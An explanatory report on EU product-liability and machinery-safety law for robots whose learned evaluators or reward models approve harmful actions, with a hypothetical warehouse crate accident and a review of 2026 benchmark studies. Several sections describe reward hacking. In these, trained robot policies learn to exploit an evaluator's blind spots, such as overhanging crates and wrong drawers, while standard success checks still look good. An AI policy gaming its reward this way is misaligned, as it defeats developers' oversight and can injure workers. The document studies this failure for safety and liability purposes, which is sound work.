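# Who Is Liable When a Robot's Learned Evaluator Approves Harmful Behaviour: EU Law on Reward Models in Robotics

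## How a learned evaluator comes to approve a harmful action

A foundation model is a large neural network that a developer trains once on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. Older industrial robots follow movements that someone programmed step by step. In a robot that runs on a foundation model, a trained model called the policy turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "put the crate on shelf 3", into movements of the arm and wheels. The usual kind of policy is a vision-language-action model.

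Developers also need to evaluate the robot's movements, and they increasingly use a second trained model to score or approve them. Such models have several names in the literature, including reward model, success detector, verifier and run-time monitor. The term "learned evaluator" covers them all.

When a learned evaluator mistakenly approves a movement that injures someone, several companies have contributed to the accident, and three EU laws affect which of them is liable. The Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), governs compensation for injuries from defective products. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets the safety requirements that a robot must meet before sale. The AI Act, which the EU amended in July 2026, adds requirements for AI systems that affect safety. New rules under all three take effect between December 2026 and August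 2028.

Most robots in use today do not raise this problem. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, put the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million and describe most deployed robots as single-purpose machines that repeatedly do tasks such as spray-painting cars or assembling circuit boards. But pick-and-place robots already sort goods and shift pallets in warehouses, and developers are trying to make them more versatile, with reliability as the obstacle. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. No supervisor can watch every movement closely enough to find those mistakes, which is a large part of why an automatic evaluator is appealing.

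### Coded tests and learned judgments

For a robot with a single job, an engineer can write the test of success by hand. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, describe the typical form: the distance from an object to its target, plus a condition specific to the task, such as a bowl resting on a plate with the gripper open. For a warehouse crate the rule might be:

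success = 1 if d < 3 cm and the gripper is open; otherwise success = 0

Here d is the distance between the centre of the crate and the centre of its slot on the shelf, and the engineer chose the 3 cm. If a crate lands 15 cm too far back, d is 15 cm and the rule returns 0. Anyone who reads the rule can also see what it leaves out, such as whether the crate is upright.

The rule needs a value for d. A simulator supplies it directly, but in a real building the robot must estimate it from its sensors. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 methods for checking robot behaviour, points out that a written criterion holds only where the estimates and physical assumptions behind it match the task. It lists the plain true-or-false check on the final state as a method for simulation only.

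The other difficulty is the labour of writing rules, because a policy that follows spoken or written instructions can attempt many tasks, and each needs its own. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe this task-by-task engineering as brittle and the traditional alternative, human feedback, as labour-intensive.

A learned evaluator replaces all the rules with one model. Liang and colleagues write it as a function, y = F(g, e), where g is the task specification (usually the instruction), e is the evidence (usually video) and y is the score. F need not contain anything that corresponds to the distance d. The model has learned from recorded examples which images tend to go with which labels, and it applies those associations to new images.

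The labels therefore matter a good deal. Wu and colleagues started from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a general model that takes images and text as input and produces text. They drew recordings from 24 data sources, which included real robots, people handling objects, and simulations. They took 11 frames at equal intervals from each recording and labelled each frame with its position in time, from 0.0 at the start to 1.0 at the end. Because the recordings showed successful or exemplary attempts, a later frame counted as closer to success. Nobody marked any frame as safe or dangerous. They then trained three separate evaluators. The first returns a progress score in steps of 0.1. The second compares two frames and returns +1 or −1 according to which is closer to the goal. The third returns 1 if the image meets the requirements of the task and 0 if it does not.

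A success score measures performance on the task. Wan and colleagues classify evaluators by what their scores measure, and they list task success and safety separately. An evaluator's score can correctly indicate that a crate is on the shelf without indicating whether the crate will stay there. Scores that look alike can also mean different things. Liang and colleagues note that one evaluator's score may be the probability that the task is complete, while another's only ranks one attempt against others.

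The camera's view also limits what an evaluator can judge. Liang and colleagues ran 27 evaluators on videos of real robots, including clips in which the decisive detail was hidden from the camera, and none signalled that the necessary view was missing. A person who could not see the back of a shelf might walk round and look, but the evaluator returns a number anyway. At least one design in their survey, ProgressLM, can return "unanswerable", so the defect is not inherent in the technology.

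Companies have an understandable reason to accept these weaknesses. Wan and colleagues compare human judges, written rules, trained models and the policy's own internal signals by availability (how cheap, early and frequent the verdicts are) and credibility (how informative a high score is about the task). Across the four, credibility falls as availability rises. A company that wants a verdict on every movement will therefore tend to choose a more available source, even though it is less credible.

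### Training, release and run time

The same evaluator can do different jobs. Wu and colleagues propose using their 0-or-1 model to check success, supply rewards and filter recordings. The main legal difference between these jobs is whether the evaluator is still part of the robot when the accident happens.

In training, the evaluator supplies the reward, a number that the training algorithm tries to make as large as possible. The policy attempts the task, the evaluator scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Wu and colleagues state the aim as maximising

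J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · r(imageₜ, instruction) ]

where r is the evaluator's score at time t, γ is a factor that gives later scores less weight, and E denotes the average over many attempts. An evaluator in this job is a reward model. Its errors do not stay isolated, because the algorithm pushes the policy towards whatever scores well, and that includes whatever scores well by mistake. For this reason, Liang and colleagues argue, the accuracy an evaluator needs grows with the pressure that training puts on its score. Once training is over, the developer can leave the reward model behind and ship the policy alone.

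A robot maker can also use an evaluator to decide whether to release a robot. It runs the finished policy through a series of trials, has the evaluator score the videos, and starts deliveries if enough of them pass. Earlier in development, the evaluator's scores can determine which recordings a policy learns from. Wu and colleagues gave recordings with higher progress scores more weight in training. They tested this on four real-world tasks and two robot platforms, and the resulting policies did better on all four tasks than policies from ordinary training on demonstrations. Liang and colleagues found that the best evaluators rank whole attempts well enough for selection and filtering. This gives less support for using them in release tests, because a ranking can be correct even when every attempt in it is unsafe.

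Finally, the evaluator can operate at run time alongside the policy, where its output permits, stops or changes an action. SAFE, one of the systems that Liang and colleagues describe, reads the policy's internal signals and computes a running failure score. It raises an alarm when the score first crosses a threshold that its developers set from successful runs. Other run-time evaluators rank several candidate movements so that the robot can carry out the best one. The evaluator often has to judge an action before the task ends because, as Wan and colleagues observe, a single incorrect action can ruin the task or damage the hardware. A run-time evaluator is either on board the robot or accessed over a network. Its false positive (its approval of behaviour that failed or was unsafe) can be the last step before harm becomes possible.

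### The falling crate

In a hypothetical accident, a warehouse robot lifts a crate of machine parts onto a high shelf and pushes it in too far, so that 15 of the crate's 40 centimetres stick out over the aisle behind. The robot's camera faces the front of the shelf, and the crate blocks its view of the back edge. A learned evaluator takes the video and the instruction as input and scores placements like this as successes. A few minutes later, the robot jolts the shelf while setting down another crate, and the first crate falls on a worker in the aisle behind and breaks her shoulder.

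The coded rule above would have returned 0 for this placement, provided the robot had an accurate position for the crate. With the same single camera, the robot might not have had one.

Four companies are involved. The robot maker builds the machine and sells it under its own name. The policy supplier trained the policy. The evaluator supplier trained the evaluator and licensed it to either the robot maker or the policy supplier. The deploying company runs the warehouse and employs the worker. One firm can fill several of these roles, and a large developer may well train both the policy and the evaluator, but it helps to distinguish the roles because each carries its own legal duties.

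In the training version of the case, the policy supplier used the evaluator as a reward model. The practice cameras had the same blind spot, so a crate that hung over the back edge earned the same score as one that sat squarely on the shelf. A crate that stuck out at the front was visible and lost points. Pushing crates too far back was therefore a more reliable way to score well, and the policy learned to do it over many attempts. The robot the deploying company bought contains the policy but not the evaluator.

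In the release version, the policy supplier trained the policy without the evaluator, and the robot maker licensed the evaluator to test the policy. The maker filmed ten thousand trial placements. The evaluator passed nearly all of them, including those that left crates overhanging, and the maker relied on that result to begin deliveries. The mistake can also enter earlier, during training. If the policy supplier uses the evaluator to choose which recorded placements the policy will imitate, the placements with overhanging crates stay in the collection and the policy copies them.

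In the run-time version, the robot maker installs the evaluator on the robot itself. The gripper releases each crate only if the evaluator scores the placement above 0.9. Otherwise, the robot stops and calls a person. On the day of the accident, the evaluator scores the placement at 0.97, so the gripper opens.

The same physical accident leaves different evidence depending on when the evaluator was used. If it was used at run time, the robot may hold a log of the score that released the crate. If it was used in training, the records are older and held by the policy supplier, and no single score explains the push, because many scores together shaped the robot's behaviour.

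### What may be sold and who pays

Safety law governs what a company may sell, and it applies before any accident. Under the Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer must assess the risks of its machine and design it to eliminate hazards or, where that is impossible, minimise the risks. It must then complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the machine meets the Regulation's essential health and safety requirements. The manufacturer can do this alone for many machines, but certain categories listed in Annex I require a notified body, an independent organisation with official authority to carry out such assessments. These categories include machinery with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". A manufacturer that breaks the rules can face a recall and penalties, but these do not compensate the worker with the broken shoulder.

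Her compensation depends on liability law, which has two main kinds. Under fault liability, the claimant must show that somebody failed to take proper care, for example that the evaluator supplier ignored warnings about hidden views, or that the deploying company let people walk behind shelves that the robot was loading. Under strict liability, she does not have to prove that anyone was careless. Article 10 of the Product Liability Directive requires her to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) describes the same arrangement for software agents, where the company that sells one under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to persons, but not for money the agent loses.

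Strict liability under the Directive falls mainly on manufacturers and others in the supply chain. A claim against a company that only uses the robot will normally rest on national law, and the Directive does not affect national claims based on something other than a product defect. Whether the EU should also have liability rules specific to AI is still disputed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported in October that EU lawmakers were split over bringing such rules back.

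Safety law and liability law are separate, but a breach of safety law can help a claimant establish liability. If the worker shows that the robot did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to protect against the kind of injury she suffered, the court must presume under Article 10 that the robot was defective, and the defendant must then rebut that presumption.

The evaluator's role affects whether it falls within the relevant legal definitions. The Machinery Regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. A run-time check that keeps the gripper closed until the crate is secure is at least a plausible candidate, but a reward model that stayed on the policy supplier's servers performs no function on the machine. The Product Liability Directive raises a similar difficulty by defining a component as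 a tangible or intangible item that is part of a product or connected to it. An evaluator on board the robot easily fits that definition, while one that only shaped the policy during training, or only graded the trial videos, fits it poorly, even though its error may have contributed just as much to the crate's fall.

### Which rules govern which robot

Which law applies depends largely on when the robot was placed on the market, meaning when it was first supplied in the EU. Under EU product law, each unit generally has its own date, rather than one date covering the whole robot model, so two identical robots that the maker delivered a week apart can fall under different rules.

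| Law | What it settles | When the new rules apply | What governs robots sold earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Who compensates the injured person | Products first supplied or put into service after 8 December 2026 | Directive 85/374/EEC |
| Machinery Regulation | What a machine maker may sell | From 20 January 2027 | Directive 2006/42/EC |
| AI requirements for machinery, which the European Union ordered in July 2026 | What machines with safety-relevant AI must meet in addition | By 2 August 2028 | The machinery rules in force at the time of sale |

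The first date in the table is a corrected one. As first published, the Product Liability Directive covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the old directive covered those placed on the market before 9 December, so neither covered a robot that reached the market on that day. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the 9 to an 8, so the new directive now covers 9 December as well. Because the law is a directive, it works through national statutes, which the Member States must have in force by 9 December. In *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, Nicolas (2026) pointed out to German readers the directive's most visible change, which is that it expressly covers apps, software and AI systems.

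The Commission must write the AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are binding rules that a law empowers it to adopt. The date was postponed to 2028 partly because technical standards were late, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains.

If the robot maker first supplied the robot in the crate case in March 2027, the new liability rules and the Machinery Regulation both apply to it. The detailed AI requirements do not, unless the Commission acts well before its deadline. A robot first supplied in the last days of December 2026 falls under the new liability law but the old safety law.

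Under Article 52 of the Machinery Regulation, Member States may not block the resale of machines that first went on sale before 20 January 2027 and met the 2006 directive at that time, although national authorities can already use the Regulation's enforcement chapter against such machines if they prove dangerous. The cut-off for the AI Act's own requirements is more generous. If one unit of a high-risk system was lawfully on the market before the cut-off date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt, as long as the design does not change significantly. The amendment has no matching provision for the delegated acts on machinery, so makers cannot yet know whether a robot model from 2027 may stay on sale unchanged after those acts apply.

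If the warehouse bought its robot in 2025 and the maker adds a new run-time evaluator in a 2027 update, the 1985 liability directive still governs the robot as sold. But software is itself a product under the new Product Liability Directive, so the evaluator's supplier could face the new rules while the robot maker argues that the old ones cover the machine. No court can have ruled on this, because the new rules cover only products that reach the market from 9 December 2026.

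## How often learned evaluators approve bad behaviour in experiments

Whichever rules apply in the crate case, the companies will disagree about whether the evaluator's approval was a rare event or a mistake they should have expected. Several research groups published relevant experiments in 2026. They used learned evaluators to score robot behaviour whose outcome people or simulators had already established, then compared the scores with those outcomes.

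For safety, the most important figure is usually how often an evaluator produces false positives:

false-positive rate = failed attempts approved ÷ all failed attempts

An evaluator can be accurate overall and still have a high false-positive rate, which is the share of failures it approves. If a robot succeeds in 95 of 100 attempts, an evaluator that approves everything is right 95% of the time but has a false-positive rate of 100%, because it approves all five failures. Researchers often report other measures, so their figures may not show how often an evaluator approves bad behaviour.

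### Perfect scores for failed attempts

For *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) assembled a test set of 2,831 recordings of 14 types of robot. Each recording has an instruction and a score from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion), and a person checked every score against the video. The researchers then used 22 models to score the recordings and calculated how far each model's scores were from the correct ones on average.

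RoboReward 8B, the paper's own evaluator, had the lowest average error, at 0.665 points. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini followed at 0.691. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained specifically for robotics, came eleventh at 0.906, and the weakest model had an error of 1.607. Errors also varied considerably between robots. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.100 on one collection of recordings and 1.394 on another, which showed a two-armed robot. A low average error is therefore weak evidence of how accurately an evaluator will score a robot that the test did not include.

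The average error counts a failed attempt scored 5 instead of 3 the same as a success scored 3 instead of 5, so the benchmark figures do not provide a false-positive rate. However, Lee and colleagues describe individual mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. In one recording, the robot had to pull out a drawer. The gripper missed the handle and collapsed to one side, the drawer stayed shut, and the model gave 5 out of 5. In another, the robot had to put a toy monkey on a towel. The recording ended with the monkey still in the air above the towel, and the model again gave 5. The model also made the opposite mistake, giving 2 points to a robot that had opened the drawer.

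The researchers then asked the same model to describe the videos. It identified the objects correctly, including the label on a can of green beans, but it also described the gripper closing around the drawer handle and dragging the box, which had not happened. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model infers a typical course of events from partial evidence. An evaluator's written explanation may therefore repeat the error in its score, and a robot maker should not treat it as a second check.

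Part of the problem is a shortage of recorded failures, since most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations. Lee and colleagues therefore created failures by pairing a video with an instruction it did not fulfil, or by cutting the video short. Without these examples, the error of their smaller model rose from 0.845 to 1.450. But a shortened video of a successful placement still doesn't show a crate being dropped or badly balanced.

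### Four tests with real failures

Liang and colleagues used failures that arose naturally. Their benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, contains 1,117 videos from a platform where trained policies attempt standard tasks with real robots. It covers 52 tasks and five types of robot. Annotators marked when a robot achieved or lost each part of its task. The 27 evaluators consist of 19 specialised ones, seven general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and one model that chooses between fixed answers.

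The researchers sorted selected videos into four "contrast suites". In the first, the robot makes plausible movements that have no effect, such as wiping a table with an empty gripper. In the second, it breaks a constraint in the instruction, for example by putting an object in the wrong place. In the third, it achieves something and later undoes it. In the fourth, the camera does not show enough to judge the task.

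For the first two suites, Liang and colleagues calculated something close to a false-positive rate. They counted how many of the 34 failed attempts received a final score at least as high as the median score of fully completed attempts at the same task. The share ranged from 3% for Flora-Rewarder to 72% for VLAC-8B, both specialised evaluators. A company that set its pass mark at that median would approve these failures.

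The researchers also tested whether scores fall when things go wrong. They compared moments one second apart and found 17,381 steps in which the state of the task changed, of which 1,702 were setbacks. Precision (P) is the share of an evaluator's score drops that coincided with a setback. Recall (R) is the share of setbacks at which the score dropped. A common way to combine them is:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

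A perfect evaluator would have an F1 of 1. An evaluator that lowered its score at every step would detect every setback, but its precision would be 0.098, giving an F1 of about 0.18 over the whole benchmark. The table shows the failed attempts that scored like successes, then the F1 for setbacks in each suite. The two general models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, received whole videos. The last row is the progress evaluator of Wu and colleagues.

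| Evaluator | Failures scored like successes | Motion without effect | Broken constraint | Achievement later lost | Decisive view missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | 3% | 0.274 | 0.185 | 0.317 | 0.208 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6% | 0.352 | 0.114 | 0.438 | 0.291 |
| Robometer | 9% | 0.144 | 0.147 | 0.262 | 0.205 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% | 0.333 | 0.112 | 0.419 | 0.243 |
| VLAC-Cut | 50% | 0.232 | 0.229 | 0.335 | 0.205 |
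| Large Reward Models | 56% | 0.153 | 0.081 | 0.175 | 0.138 |

The evaluators did worst on broken constraints. In 54 of the setbacks, the robot had put something in the wrong place. General models that received whole videos caught at most 6% of these, and no specialised evaluator caught more than half. The same general models caught between 12% and 39% of the setbacks that followed a drop or a failed release. A wrong placement is harder to spot than a drop because it looks like progress unless the evaluator checks the destination. In one video, Claude Opus 5.5 raised its score to full progress when the robot released a product into the wrong basket.

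This is fairly close to the crate case. The robot grasps, carries and releases the crate without difficulty, and the only fault is the crate's position relative to the back edge of the shelf.

The results for lost achievements are better but uneven. In one recording, a robot that was putting books back knocked over the whole shelf. Liang and colleagues plotted nine evaluators' scores for this video, and five of the scores fell almost to zero. VLAC-Cut's score ended higher than before the shelf fell, although it had the best overall F1 for setbacks among the specialised evaluators that used a single camera. The data included only 66 steps with lost achievements, from seven attempts, so the percentages for them are rough.

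Developers often validate evaluators by checking whether later frames of a successful video receive higher scores, but this check would miss most of these weaknesses. Liang and colleagues included a control that ignored the video and returned only the elapsed time, and it achieved a perfect result. They then examined 131 attempts in which the robot suffered a setback or did not finish. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the scores tracked elapsed time more closely than the state of the task in most of these attempts. Evaluators trained on frames labelled by their position in time, as in the work of Wu and colleagues, could easily make this error.

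Some evaluators are nevertheless good at picking the best attempts. When the researchers kept the top tenth by final score, all of the attempts Robometer selected were full successes, as were 93% of RoboReward's, compared with 47% of a random selection. But results for the top tenth are little evidence of how well an evaluator judges the other attempts, and in the release version of the crate case, the evaluator passed nearly all of the trial placements.

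### When the camera cannot see the answer

Poor camera views are common even on a platform built for testing. Annotators marked 374 of the 1,117 videos as showing only part of the necessary evidence and 28 as showing too little to judge. When Liang and colleagues compared good and poor views of the same attempts, 24 of 26 evaluators were worse at telling progress from setbacks with the poor view.

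The most telling test used 22 video views in which the task was not visible at all. The researchers gave the general models pairs of images from these views and asked whether the later image showed progress. Six of the seven models reported progress in 55% to 99% of the steps.

None of the 27 evaluators indicated that the decisive view was missing, but the design of the test partly explains this. The specialised evaluators return a score for every input, and the instructions to the general models allowed only +1 or −1 for each pair of images. The experiment therefore does not show that these models would fail to detect a blocked view if prompted to check for one. When the general models received whole videos, their scores stayed nearly constant on the 22 blind views, which is a reasonable response even though the test counted it as an error.

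The interface is still a serious weakness for a robot maker. If the software that controls the gripper accepts only a number, the evaluator cannot signal that the back of the shelf is out of view. ProgressLM allows an "unanswerable" response, but this solves only part of the problem because, according to Liang and colleagues, that response indicates a mismatch with a reference demonstration, not a missing view.

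Extra cameras help more reliably. All four versions of the Robo-Dopamine evaluator improved with additional views, and they did better with a poor view plus two others than with one good view alone. GPT-6.1 Sol also improved when it compared pairs of moments from three cameras. Flora-Rewarder, which receives all the views tiled into one image, did not improve. In the crate case, a camera behind the shelf would probably have helped if the evaluator could combine the two views.

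### Unsafe movements that look like progress

A robot can finish a task and still do damage on the way. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compares three reward models with human judges who scored real robots on seven types of task. For each pair of attempts at the same task, it checks whether the model and the human preferred the same one. Guessing would give 50% agreement.

The models agreed with the humans on 72% to 77% of pairs when the robot only had to pick something up and put it down. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s for pouring and for turning objects, and to between 52% and 62% for using tools. The models were least reliable on tasks where success depends on how carefully the robot works.

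These percentages show disagreement but not whether the models were too lenient, because a model that was too strict could also rank attempts wrongly. The evidence of leniency comes from individual recordings. In one, the robot was instructed to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but the scores of all three models kept rising. In another, nuts spilled outside the plate while two of the models kept raising their scores. The lid example is especially relevant to safety because the instruction included the constraint, so the models had the information they needed to penalise the collision.

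Tian and colleagues attribute this to the lack of recorded bad behaviour. To test the explanation, they gave one reward model examples of failures before it scored new attempts. Describing failures in words made little difference, but videos of real failures raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks. For pouring and tool use, the model improved by about 10% only when the examples also showed how the score should change from moment to moment.

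Another possible explanation is that an evaluator that sees only images has no information about force, touch or sound, and perhaps no amount of training data would compensate for that. Tian and colleagues reply that the human judges could assess these attempts without such information. This is a good answer for the collision with the bowl, but it is less convincing for a crate whose back edge nobody can see, because a human with the same video would also have to guess. Another proposal is to have the evaluator estimate its own uncertainty, but developers would still need examples of failure to find out how often it approves them.

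### Raising the pass mark

If an evaluator approves too much, the simplest remedy is to demand a higher score. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, did this in a system that trains policies partly on generated video. A video model predicts what the cameras would show if the robot acted, an evaluator judges the predicted attempts, and the policy learns from those that pass. The evaluator began as a general model with four billion parameters. It was not accurate enough in that form, so the researchers trained it further on real attempts that they had labelled as successes or failures. The rule for approval is:

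approve if P("yes" | video, instruction) > α

P is the probability the evaluator assigns to "yes" when asked whether the robot completed the task, and α is the pass mark. Guo and colleagues report that applying this pass mark substantially reduced false positives.

If a developer raises α from 0.5 to 0.8, the evaluator rejects every attempt with a probability between those values that it would previously have approved, including those in which the robot succeeded. Losing good attempts mattered little to Guo and colleagues because they generated 500 for each task. The resulting policies succeeded 39.2 percentage points more often than the original policy, and 11.6 points of that came from the generated attempts.

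A warehouse pays more each time the evaluator wrongly rejects a good placement, because the robot stops and a worker has to attend to it. At 10,000 placements a day, an evaluator that wrongly rejected 2% of good placements would cause about 200 unnecessary staff calls a day. The deploying company would have a strong incentive to ask for a lower pass mark, and the robot maker would have to decide whether to allow it.

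A higher pass mark also doesn't stop bad behaviour that the evaluator wrongly scores above the new mark. In the run-time version of the crate case, the maker could raise the mark from 0.9 to 0.95 and the crate would still fall, because the evaluator's score was 0.97.

Conformal prediction is a more principled way to choose a threshold. The developer runs a predictor on cases with known outcomes, records its errors and uses them to calculate a margin for later predictions. If the developer sets the margin at the 95th percentile of those errors, about 95% of later outcomes will fall within it. Wan and colleagues stress that this holds only if the later cases come from the same pool as the earlier ones. They note that training a policy against the evaluator breaks this condition, because training changes the behaviour that the evaluator has to judge.

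Generated video is another source of false positives. Guo and colleagues tested the video model separately by replaying recorded movements from 50 real clips, 30 of successes and 20 of failures. A version trained only on expert demonstrations showed 11 of the 20 failures as successes. After training on the robot's own attempts, including failed ones, it showed only one failure as a success, but the number of successes it showed as failures rose from two to four. An evaluator could judge such a video correctly and still approve a movement that would fail in reality, so a maker that runs its release tests on generated video has to check both the video model and the evaluator.

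### Training a policy on flawed scores

The experiments so far tested only the evaluator, with the robots' behaviour fixed. In training, the policy adapts to the evaluator's scores, which can help. Lee and colleagues trained a real robot arm on two tasks with rewards from different sources and tested each resulting policy in 20 trials. With rewards from RoboReward 8B, the success rate rose from 5% to 50% for moving a toy monkey and from 10% to 80% for opening a drawer. With rewards from a human, the rates reached 75% and 90%. With rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, the less accurate evaluator, they reached only 10% and 45%.

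These success rates do not show whether the failures became more dangerous. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined this in *CriticHack*, using Robometer as the reward model to train a simulated robot to open the middle drawer. Before training, the robot opened the correct drawer in 17.2% of attempts and the upper drawer instead in another 14.1%. After training, both figures had risen by more than ten percentage points, to about 27% and 25%.

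The researchers then trained the same policy with the simulator's own measure of whether the middle drawer was open. Success rose by 13.9 points, while wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.6 points, within the margin of error. The reward model therefore caused the difference. RoboReward 8B had the same effect as Robometer.

The effect also appeared on a physical robot, where Luo and colleagues ran 120 trials with each type of policy. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% to 24.2% after training with Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training with the simulator's measure. The size of the difference between the two trained groups is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 percentage points.

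This is a form of reward hacking, in which a policy obtains a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. It is hard to spot because the usual checks come out well. Developers normally check that the reward model scores successes above failures and that the robot's success rate rises during training. Here the success rate rose, and Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time.

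That 85% is an average over two very different kinds of failure. Wrong-drawer attempts made up about 17% of the failures, and against these Robometer preferred the success only 54% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. Against the other failures, in which the robot usually achieved little, it did so about 91% of the time:

0.17 × 0.54 + 0.83 × 0.91 ≈ 0.85

The easy comparisons hide the difficult ones. The same arithmetic explains why training makes the wrong behaviour more common. Luo and colleagues use a standard formula for training with a penalty for moving too far from the original behaviour. For each type of outcome c:

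new share of c = old share of c × E[e^(r/β) | c] ÷ E[e^(r/β)]

Here r is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and E is an average over attempts by the original policy. The first average covers only attempts with outcome c, and the second covers all attempts. When the penalty is strong, an outcome becomes more common if its average reward is higher than the average over all attempts, even if successes score higher still. In the drawer experiment, wrong-drawer attempts averaged 0.61, successes 0.64 and all attempts 0.32, so both wrong-drawer attempts and successes became more common, and other outcomes became less common.

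Suppose, with invented numbers for the crate example, that the untrained policy places 20% of crates squarely, leaves 10% overhanging at the back and fails visibly with the other 70%. The evaluator cannot see the back edge, so it scores both square and overhanging crates 0.9 and visible failures 0.1. With β = 0.5, the formula predicts 45% square placements, 23% overhanging ones and 32% visible failures. The policy supplier's success rate would more than double, but so would the rate of dangerous placements.

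The formula is exact only for an idealised form of training. Real training can also produce behaviour that the original policy never showed, and Luo and colleagues treat their prediction as an approximation. A flawed reward model does not always do harm. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube next to a decoy cube. Before training, the researchers predicted that Robometer would encourage stacking the decoy in only one of three arrangements. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts in that arrangement and disappeared in the other two.

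A developer can make this prediction before training begins, because it needs only the original policy's attempts. The developer runs the policy, labels the outcomes, and compares the average score of each dangerous outcome with the average score of the attempts it could replace. In the experiments this took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. The prediction was right in all nine studies, and the researchers had made it before training in seven of them. The comparison will miss a dangerous outcome, such as overhanging crates, if the developer has not thought to include a category for it.

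Luo and colleagues also fixed the problem. After each simulated attempt, they moved every object that the instruction did not mention back to its starting position and had Robometer score new images of the result. Opening the wrong drawer then earned no reward, and the increase in wrong-drawer failures disappeared. This fix would not help with the crate, because there the robot moves the right object to the wrong position. The policy supplier would have to give the evaluator a view of the back edge or add a measurement of the overhang.

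### How other kinds of checker compare

An evaluator's weaknesses are easier to assess when compared with those of the alternatives. Wan and colleagues also survey human judges, written rules and internal policy signals, each of which has a different weakness in the crate case.

A human judge's assessment comes closest to the task's actual purpose, and a human can apply common sense about people in the next aisle. But people are expensive and sometimes inconsistent, so developers mostly use their judgments to train or test a cheaper evaluator. Some systems keep a person available and use a learned model to trigger a limited number of requests for help. This saves labour, but the person is called only if the model detects a problem.

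Rules can provide much stronger assurance. A formal specification can return a margin as well as a verdict. If the limit for the overhang is 2 cm and the crate sticks out by 15 cm, the margin is −13 cm. Some methods calculate every position that a robot can reach and allow a movement only if the robot can still stop safely. Wan and colleagues describe one that lets an arm act near a person only if it can stop completely before the person could get within its range. Its developers tested it in simulation with recorded human movements.

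A guarantee that a robot arm will not hit anyone does not cover a crate that falls minutes later, unless the engineers included the crate's stability in their model. Some systems have a language model write the rules. Wan and colleagues found that one of these, Code-as-Monitor, tests whether the generated code runs but not whether it matches what the task requires.

Signals from inside the policy, such as its uncertainty about the next movement, take almost no effort to obtain, but they describe the policy rather than the world. If thousands of rewarded attempts have taught a policy to push crates too far back, it may show no uncertainty when it does so again.

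The survey ranks learned evaluators between written rules and these internal signals in credibility, and their reliability depends on how closely the new situation resembles their training data. Wan and colleagues observe that robot benchmarks routinely report the policy's success rate but much less often report the error rate of the success check itself. A buyer who sees a 99% success rate should therefore ask who or what counted the successes.

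### From laboratory errors to a foreseeable accident

None of these experiments measured injuries. Most scored whether the robot completed its task, so a harmless mistake such as opening the wrong drawer counted as much as one that could break someone's shoulder. The robots were mostly arms in laboratories or on test platforms, doing short tasks with no one nearby. A warehouse may be easier for an evaluator because the work is repetitive, or harder because the lighting changes and people walk about.

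The samples are also small for any claim about safety. Flora-Rewarder's 3% is about one wrongly approved attempt out of 34 failed ones. Even an evaluator that made no mistakes on 34 independent failed attempts could have a true false-positive rate of up to about 8%, at the 95% confidence level. Engineering standards for safety functions set targets for dangerous failures per hour of operation, and no figure in these papers can be converted into an hourly rate.

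The experiments are more informative about which mistakes to expect. All of these papers appeared in 2026, so by the March 2027 sale in the crate case, a robot maker could have known that a learned evaluator may return a confident score when the camera cannot see the decisive detail. This finding is the closest match to the run-time version of the case, and the maker could have discovered without a benchmark that its camera faced the front of the shelf. The range from 3% to 72% is a reason not to rely on any evaluator in a release test without checking its verdicts on the maker's own robot. A policy supplier that used the evaluator in training could have known from Luo and colleagues that dangerous failures can become more frequent even as the success rate rises, and could have used their method to look for such failures.

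The later part of the accident is harder to predict from this research. These benchmarks do not test whether an evaluator can tell that a crate will stay on a shelf when the robot jolts it. Tian and colleagues mention unstable placements among the faults that reward models overlook, but they did not measure how often reward models miss them. A maker would have to combine this research with ordinary engineering knowledge about loads on shelves. It could also have had people inspect a few hundred of its ten thousand trial placements from behind the shelf, which would have revealed overhanging crates if they were at all common.

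## How engineering standards treat coded and learned safety functions

The standards that limit dangerous failures per hour date from a time when safety functions consisted of switches, relays and hand-written programs. A typical example is a light curtain, which sends a row of light beams across the opening to a machine. When a person breaks a beam, a controller cuts the power before they can reach the moving parts. A robot maker can justify a light curtain with a calculation and test records, but cannot yet justify a learned evaluator in the same way.

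### From a hazard to an hourly limit

Under ISO 12100, the general standard on machine safety, the maker begins by listing the ways the machine could hurt someone, then estimates each risk and reduces those that are too high. Lundteigen (2026) ranks the ways to reduce risk in *Machine Safety*, a course text for engineering students in Norway, with safer design first, safeguards such as light curtains second, and warnings and training last.

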